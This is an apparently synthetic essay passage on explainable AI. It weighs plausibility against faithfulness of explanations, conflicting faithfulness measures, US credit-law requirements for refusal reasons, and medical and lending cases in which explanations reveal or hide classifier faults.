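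A poor match could come from the heatmaps instead of the classifiers. Fel and colleagues used plain gradients, which passed Adebayo and colleagues' test, but they also ran an experiment that doesn't need heatmaps. They showed 199 people pictures in which only part of the important area was visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether there was an animal. They tested the classifiers on the same pictures and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the area appeared. Again, the more accurate classifiers were less like people, and BagNet33 was the closest to them.

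Fel and colleagues suggest two reasons. The classifiers may have become better than people at classifying these pictures, or they may have learned shortcuts such as typical backgrounds. The difference matters for the argument from coherence, because only shortcuts would mean that the classifiers have failed to learn how the world works. In either case, the classifiers' reasons are unlike people's, so h is lower than one would guess from accuracy alone.

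A classifier can be accurate and also have human-like reasons. Fel and colleagues retrained four networks with an added penalty for the difference between the gradient heatmap and the players' choices. One of them, a vision transformer, went from a 28.7% match to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. The closer match is weak evidence by itself, since the network was trained to produce it. More convincingly, the retrained transformer also behaved more like people in the animal experiment, which wasn't part of the training. Someone explaining a classifier trained this way therefore has an independent reason to expect familiar features.

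These classifiers are now old. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same trade-off with the same figures, and Fel and colleagues didn't have the resources to retrain the largest models of 2022. Earlier work they reviewed found that newer networks had become more like people at recognising objects obscured by noise, but worse at predicting activity in the brain's visual areas. I wouldn't assume that the trade-off holds for current models, or for loan applications, where there is no image background to exploit but the records contain other shortcuts.

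### The case against plausibility as a criterion

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that because plausibility differs from faithfulness, nobody should use people's judgments of an explanation to test whether it is faithful. People who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the classifier and wouldn't need one. Reference explanations written by annotators can't test faithfulness either, since they describe what the classifier ought to do.

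They also warn against inferring that explanations are faithful because they help users make better decisions, and imagine a system that shows why. It highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations, and their decisions improve. But every explanation is false, because the highlights had nothing to do with the classifier's decision. A coherent explanation from this system is evidence that the answer is right, but not of how the classifier reached it.

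*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) recommends that researchers stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. It compares an explanation method to a telescope, which is meant to show what is there. Astronomers wouldn't choose a telescope by how closely its images matched their expectations.

Their main worry is misleading explanations, by which they mean plausible explanations of wrong decisions. If developers make every explanation more plausible without regard to whether the decision is right, they also make the wrong decisions more persuasive. Jin and colleagues prove that this limits what a person and a classifier can achieve together. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, and the doctor accepts 70% of the classifier's answers, whether they are right or wrong. When she rejects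 an answer she relies on her own judgment. Together they are right

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%

of the time, which is worse than the classifier alone. No acceptance rate can do better than 90%, because the result is always an average of the two accuracies. If she instead accepts 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and is still right in 80% of the cases where she relies on herself, the figure rises to 94.7%. Plausibility can help her do this only if explanations of right answers are more plausible than explanations of wrong ones.

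The proof assumes that the doctor accepts or rejects answers based only on how plausible their explanations are. A real doctor also looks at the scan and may reject a wrong answer however plausible its explanation is, so the theorem limits how much plausibility can help doctors but not how well they can do overall.

The evidence is mixed on whether classifiers are right more often when their explanations are plausible. Jin and colleagues cite their earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, in which plausibility did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions. But in another of their studies, which graded brain tumours from scans, the plausibility of explanations from 16 methods correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4 with the quality of the classifier's decision. Those correlations are too weak to rely on for a patient, but they suggest that plausibility is somewhat related to decision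 quality.

They also argue that plausibility carries no information about faithfulness once the explanation is known. In their causal diagram, the classifier and the explanation method together produce the explanation. Comparing it with a human explanation gives its plausibility, and comparing it with the classifier gives its faithfulness. If the explanation is fixed, nothing else in the diagram connects the two scores, so they are independent.

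This holds only if nothing connects the human explanation to the classifier. Often something does, because people label the training data and both people and classifiers learn from the same world. With such a connection, h and u can differ and coherence can be evidence about faithfulness, as in the first row of the table of invented values. Jin and colleagues' diagram omits the connection, so it can't show that coherence is uninformative when we have independent grounds to think a classifier shares our reasons. It does describe the usual situation, in which nobody has checked whether the classifier shares them.

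Jin and colleagues' objection to optimising for plausibility doesn't depend on the diagram. They accept that a classifier can improve when developers keep the explanation method fixed and train the classifier until its explanations look more human, as Fel and colleagues did, because this training changes the classifier's reasons. Adjusting only the explanation method makes the explanations more convincing without changing those reasons.

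### Choosing between equally faithful explanations

A defender of coherence can accept all this and use coherence only to choose between equally faithful explanations. A classifier usually has more than one true description, and people may find the familiar one easier to understand. In *ExSum* (2022), Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah have people summarise many feature attributions in rules, such as "strongly positive adjectives get high scores", and measure how many cases a rule covers, how often it holds and how precise it is. A few short rules will describe most of the scores if they follow categories that people already have; otherwise the summary will need many rules or a list of exceptions.

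Jin and colleagues concede part of this. They think familiar features are sufficient to make an explanation understandable, but not necessary. In their example, the heatmap for a classifier that tells bees from flies highlights part of a flower, and most people can't make sense of it. When a caption adds that the classifier relied on the flower, they understand the reason immediately but find it no more plausible, since no one would accept a flower as proof of a bee.

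Choosing the more coherent of two faithful explanations can also hide discrimination. Earlier studies that Jin and colleagues discuss found that developers can generate fair-looking explanations that closely match an unfair classifier's decisions. In one experiment, by Lakkaraju and Bastani, such explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair classifier for bail decisions. Suppose a lender's classifier uses postcode, which correlates with race in its data, and a rule based on income would give nearly the same decisions. The lender could then give income as the reason and report a very high score for agreement with the classifier. Readers checking for discrimination would need the explanation that names postcode, even if it seems less coherent. Coherence is therefore safer to use when choosing between wordings of the same reason than when choosing between different reasons.

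### When measures of faithfulness disagree

To choose between equally faithful explanations, someone has to measure faithfulness, and the measures disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega demonstrate this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with a classifier that has only four yes/no inputs. The score is 20 when all four are present. Removing any one of them lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Three explanations give the inputs different scores, and three standard measures judge them:

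| Explanation's scores | Prediction error (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the most faithful by one of the measures. Prediction error, which the researchers call infidelity, compares each score with the effect of removing that input alone, and the explanation 12, 3, 2, 1 matches all four effects. The other two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, depend only on which two inputs rank highest, not on the sizes of the scores. An input can matter a lot in combination with others but very little by itself, so the pair that best supports the decision need not be the pair whose removal weakens it most.

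Shanklin and colleagues think measures of faithfulness give conflicting results because explanations are ambiguous. For example, a list of two inputs can mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to support it. Once someone chooses one of these meanings, a program can test whether it is true of the classifier. People's beliefs about lending can't settle which meaning is intended or whether it is true, so the conflict between measures is not a reason to judge explanations by how sensible people find them.

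The disagreement weakens the critics' position in one respect. Their advice to use faithfulness instead of plausibility is incomplete, because a developer who follows it can still pick the measure of faithfulness that favours their own method. Developers should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results and explain the choice.

### Reasons for refusal under US credit law

US law requires lenders to explain refusals accurately, whether or not the explanation seems coherent to the applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to tell applicants the principal reasons for a refusal. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must give the actual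 reasons even when an applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness, as with the age of the applicant's car.

This puts faithfulness ahead of coherence, and the law's purpose explains why. Shanklin and colleagues recount that Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to give reasons for their decisions. A lender that had refused someone because of race could easily cite a sensible reason instead, such as a short credit history. Since the law is partly meant to reveal whether lenders have good reasons, it can't be applied on the assumption that they do.

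The text phi-2 generated for the $92,000 loan would fail as a notice because it left out the size of the loan, and the commentary doesn't allow lenders to omit a principal reason.

Several recent rule changes have not altered this requirement. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the circular had only interpreted Regulation B. In April 2026 the bureau amended the regulation. According to the summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule removes liability for practices that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, and changes the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes. The summary doesn't mention the reasons in refusal notices, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement and the commentary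 still stand. A separate rule from May 2026 ended the collection of denial reasons in small-business lending data, but this concerns what lenders report to the government. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that two organisations brought in October against the removal or narrowing of three protections in Regulation B.

The law requires less than a full explanation, however. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Nearly all applicants will assume from their own beliefs that this means they moved too recently. If a faulty classifier penalised people for staying in one place, the notice would be accurate but would mislead them. The fault would also be harder to notice, because the notice would not say that they had lived there too long, which would have sounded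 absurd.

Nor does the law settle which reasons are the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and the other with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of residence and 20 for credit utilisation, the share of their credit limit in use (the numbers are invented):

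| | Residence | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 10 | 20 |
| Average of those who just passed | 14 | 26 |
| Average of all applicants | 20 | 25 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant falls 4 points short on residence and 6 on utilisation, so utilisation comes first. Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls 10 points short on residence and 5 on utilisation, so residence comes first. Both answers are accurate and sensible. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a comparison with people near the threshold, because the notice should explain why this application was refused instead of approved and help the applicant see where the application fell short.

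Another of their examples shows that the choice can affect what applicants do. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure uses Shapley values, which split the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to credit history and utilisation. A notice with two reasons would therefore list late payments and inquiries, although correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had recorded utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone isn't a general solution, because if either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one changes nothing, so neither would be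 listed.

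## What a clash with prior knowledge can reveal

Suppose a loan officer is sure that venture loans are risky, but reads in an explanation that the venture purpose lowered an applicant's predicted risk. The explanation may be wrong about how the classifier made its prediction. If it is right, the classifier may have learned an unsound rule, perhaps from a few lucky ventures in its training data. Or the rule may be sound and the officer wrong about venture loans.

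Gilpin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that judging explanations by how reasonable they seem may not distinguish a faulty system from a faulty explanation generator. An explanation can also seem unreasonable because the reader's own beliefs are mistaken, and that case looks the same.

### The odds after a clash

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the officer learns from the clash. This example uses invented numbers and assumes at most one fault at a time.

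| Fault | Probability beforehand | Chance of a clash | After a clash | After a clash and a passed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Classifier | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Reader | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| None | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Multiplying the first two columns of numbers gives 0.05, 0.06, 0.045 and 0.015. These add up to 0.17, the overall chance of a clash. Dividing each product by 0.17 gives the probabilities after the clash. A clash can occur without any fault if, for example, the officer misreads a positive score for a below-average income as a claim that high incomes are risky.

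The clash raises the probability of a fault from 25% to 91%, but no single fault has a probability above 35%. The officer could then test the explanation, for instance by changing the loan's purpose on the form and running the classifier again. Suppose the explanation passes this test 10% of the time if the method is at fault and 90% of the time otherwise. If the explanation fails, the probability that the method is at fault is 79%. If it passes, that probability falls to 4%.

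Passing the test hardly helps the officer choose between the classifier and their own beliefs. The explanation is equally likely to pass whichever is wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 3 against the classifier. To change these odds, the officer needs evidence about borrowers. Suppose another lender's records show that venture borrowers repay well, and that this result is four times as likely if the officer is wrong as if the classifier is wrong. The odds then become 3 to 1 that the officer is wrong.

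### A heatmap that pointed to the wrong organ

*Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) includes a clear case of a faulty explanation method. The study used 36,316 chest scans to build a classifier for 80 abnormalities. When the classifier correctly found certain lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall. A radiologist would have concluded that the classifier had used the wrong region, but it had used the lungs.

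Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace such errors to one step in Grad-CAM. The last layers of an image classifier contain feature maps, which record how strongly the network detects a visual feature at each location. The gradient measures how much the score for a class would rise if the feature were stronger at that location. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole image before multiplying it by the feature map, while their own method, HiResCAM, multiplies the two location by location:

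Grad-CAM = Σ (average gradient of the map) × (feature map)

HiResCAM = Σ (gradient × feature map, at each location)

Both sums run over all the feature maps. An invented example with one map and two locations shows the effect:

| | Heart | Lung |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the feature | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.5 × 4 = 6 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0 × 4 = 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

The heart contributes nothing to the score, but Grad-CAM gives it four times as much weight as the lung. The proposed reason for the errors on the real scans is similar. The lung abnormalities and the heart are both light grey, so a feature that detects light grey responds strongly to the heart even if the classifier ignores the feature there.

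Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM's values reproduce the calculation of the score for networks that end in one fully connected layer. If Grad-CAM disagrees with HiResCAM on such a network, the error is therefore in Grad-CAM. In networks that average each feature map just before that layer, the gradient is the same at every position in a map and the methods agree, so Grad-CAM isn't always wrong. Grad-CAM had also passed the earlier test in which researchers replaced a network's parameters with random numbers, so that test can miss errors of this kind.

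### Asthma as a sign of low risk

The best-known case of an unsound rule comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that a rule-based system learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The team assumed that the most accurate models, neural networks that nobody could inspect, had learned the same rule. The team chose a less accurate but readable model because the networks might also have learned other dangerous rules.

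The explanation method can't have caused the clash here, since the rules were the model. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma tend to notice breathing problems and seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

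The doctors' belief and the model's rule therefore described different situations. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous without aggressive treatment, but the asthmatics in the records had received that treatment. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might send asthmatics home without the care that had kept their risk low. Caruana adds that an insurer predicting its costs would be right to use the rule, as long as hospitals continued to treat asthmatics in the same way. Whether the classifier is at fault can depend on what people use it for.

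The clash revealed the problem by making the doctors look for something missing from the data, which was the treatment. More records from the same hospitals would not have helped, because they would have shown the same low death rate.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the project's records of 14,199 patients. They trained a more accurate model on 9,847 of them and kept the rest for testing. Their method keeps the effect of each feature visible:

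score = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Anyone can plot each fⱼ as a curve and each fᵢⱼ as a heatmap for a pair of features. The asthma effect reappeared, and the model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. The researchers suspect that these two effects have the same cause as the asthma effect. Nobody had noticed these two effects in the 1990s because the rule-based system had not turned them into rules. An odd curve for heart rate also led the researchers to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered all normal rates as zero.

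### Surprises that turn out to be right

The asthma rule also correctly contradicted one expectation, that asthmatics in these hospitals would die more often. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen describes a case from which the reader can learn more. A classifier that detects fake hotel reviews treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception, which most people would take for a mistake. But paid writers produced the fake reviews in the dataset, describing hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as the street or the neighbourhood. Someone who learns this can use it to judge reviews without the classifier.

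People who invent reviews may commonly leave out local details, but the word "Chicago" would be of little use for judging hotels in Boston. The classifier may have learned a rule that is right for these data but too narrow for others. Chen also uses "Chicago" as an example of the opposite, a cue that people rightly recognise as irrelevant and that should make them doubt the prediction. Both descriptions are reasonable, and neither the word nor the heatmap is enough to determine which is right.

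In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a study of software for editing models, seven data scientists examined a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. Its score rose as debt increased from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level up to 8%, and then fell. Most people would expect borrowers with no debt to be the safest, but five of the seven thought the pattern made sense because people without debt may have little experience with loans.

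Two of those five nevertheless edited the model to remove the rise. One argued that other features, such as the number of open accounts, already covered experience. The other did not want a model to "punish people with no debt". A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts first. They disagreed partly about borrowers and partly about lending policy, so better evidence about borrowers would settle only part of the disagreement.

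### What a reader needs to know to notice an error

An explanation can only clash with a belief that someone already holds. Chen argues that this is why explanations alone can't show people where a classifier errs. An explanation method works from the classifier and the input, so it adds no information about the true answer beyond what the classifier already had.

Chen illustrates this with an alien who cannot understand human language. The alien learns from an explanation that a classifier associates the string "basketball" with the sports category. It can then predict the classifier's behaviour better, but it cannot tell whether basketball is a sport. A person can judge both whether a feature is relevant and whether it should push the prediction in the direction it does. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) notes that experts criticise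 explanations in both ways, but that nobody had tested which kinds of intuition people use in these decisions.

Chen's own experiment tested whether such beliefs affect agreement with a simulated classifier. The 242 participants predicted from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. For some participants, the experimenters replaced the feature names with "A" and "B", which kept them from using most of what they knew about the task. This group agreed with the classifier 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the group that saw the names.

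In the group that saw the names, 70 people believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When a prediction fitted these beliefs, they agreed with it 91% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 84% if it highlighted age. When the prediction contradicted their beliefs, they agreed with it 25% of the time or less. The explanation therefore affected agreement, but much less than the prediction did. The profiles were artificial and had no true incomes, so the experiment measured how willing people were to agree, not how well they could find errors.

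### Shortcuts that nobody was looking for

People may know a subject well and still miss a fault if they don't think to look for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with classifiers they had trained to use shortcuts. In one task, the classifier estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers added a hospital tag to the training images from the youngest age group. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the tag to other images made it choose that group more than 85% of the time. For sound classifiers, the figure was below 10%.

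They then compared heatmaps using a similarity score, where 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity. If a classifier relies on the tag, an ideal heatmap would mark only the tag.

| Comparison | Plain gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty classifier, tagged image, against the ideal heatmap | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Sound classifier, tagged image, against the same ideal | 0.56 | 0.61 |
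| Faulty against sound classifier, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.75 |

Both methods highlighted the tag even when the classifier ignored it. Someone who saw such a heatmap would have good reason to object to the tag, but would be blaming the classifier for an error in the explanation method.

The last comparison represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to inspect only images without one. With Guided Backpropagation, the faulty classifier's heatmaps look much like those of the sound classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the other methods fail here too, but the plain gradient heatmaps have a similarity of 0.37, which is weak by their own scale, so those heatmaps did change. A better reason for their conclusion is that a tag can't appear in the heatmap of an image that doesn't contain it.

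They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Shown with the predictions | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
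|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty classifier. But heatmaps and concept scores lowered its rating from 4 to 3 without lowering the sound classifier's, so these explanations seem to have raised some doubt. Only people given both a warning and concept scores rejected it. A concept score measures how much a prediction depends on an idea the user chooses, such as stripes, so the user has to suspect the shortcut before testing for it.

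*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation methods on how well they detect unknown shortcuts, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. According to its full title, some of them "may be effective". The two results are compatible if explanations of faulty and sound classifiers differ in ways that a program can measure but people don't recognise. A program still needs a sound classifier for comparison, which an engineer with a single suspect model may not have.

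The absence of a clash also gives little assurance that a decision is correct. In Chapagai and colleagues' more recent study of chest X-rays, even the convolutional network's false positives rarely had heatmaps concentrated outside the chest.

### Correcting the classifier

If the classifier is at fault, developers can use the clash to correct it. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes how knowledge gained from explanations can be used at any stage of building a model. For the pneumonia model, developers could leave patients with asthma out of the training data or set the asthma effect to zero in the finished model. They could also change how a model learns.

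Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, take this last approach. An expert marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and training then minimises

prediction error + λ₁ Σ (A × gradient)² + λ₂ Σ θ².

Here A is 1 for the parts the expert marked and 0 elsewhere, the gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to each part, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The middle term penalizes sensitivity to any part the expert marked. The last term, which is standard, keeps the parameters small.

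Ross and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the square's brightness was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so it was always 180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7. In the test images, the brightness was random. A network trained in the usual way was right on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. In one case, it classified a 7 as a 3 because of the square. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on ordinary digits.

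The expert doesn't have to mark every example. On a simpler set of images that a classifier could sort by either of two rules, marking about 5% of the images made it switch rules, and marking 50 was enough if every round of training included some of those 50. But the expert has to know what to mark, and the explanation may not show it. In another test, Ross and colleagues combined measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the classifier evidently relied on them, yet LIME identified only a tumour measurement as important.

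They propose training a series of classifiers when nobody knows which parts of the input to mark as irrelevant. After each one, the program marks the parts with the largest gradients as irrelevant and trains another, which has to rely on other parts. The second classifier in the series ignored the grey squares well enough to match the ordinary network, but a later one began to use them again. An expert chooses among the classifiers by comparing their explanations, which is easier than imagining what might be wrong with a single explanation, though the choice still depends on the expert's beliefs being right.

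The chest-scan study used a similar penalty against a fault that its authors had not planted. HiResCAM showed that the classifier partly relied on fat in the body wall to detect atherosclerosis, a disease of the blood vessels. Being overweight is a risk factor, but thin people can have the disease too. To discourage such shortcuts, the researchers penalised any evidence for an abnormality that came from outside the organ where it occurs. Marking the permitted regions by hand would have taken 30 years at one second per mark, so a program identified them by combining the locations named in radiologists' reports with automatic outlines of the organs.

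| Share of highlighted evidence in the permitted region | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| According to HiResCAM | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| According to Grad-CAM | 20.1% | 21.4% |

For one thin patient with visible atherosclerosis, the classifier's score rose from 108% to 157% above average. The penalty reduced the problem but didn't remove it, since most of the highlighted evidence was still outside the permitted regions. Researchers who measured the effect with Grad-CAM would have thought the correction had hardly worked, because a faulty explanation method can hide an improvement in the classifier just as easily as it can show a fault that doesn't exist.

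Accuracy on the original data is also a poor guide to whether a correction has worked. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, researchers and a physician edited the pneumonia model and found that its predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100. The drop could have been noise, because there were few such patients, or it could have been real, because people who live that long may have genes that help them recover. The team raised the predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004 and turned two correct predictions into false alarms. The physicians did not know whether the model was wrong, but thought it worse to deny care to someone who needed it than to treat someone who didn't.
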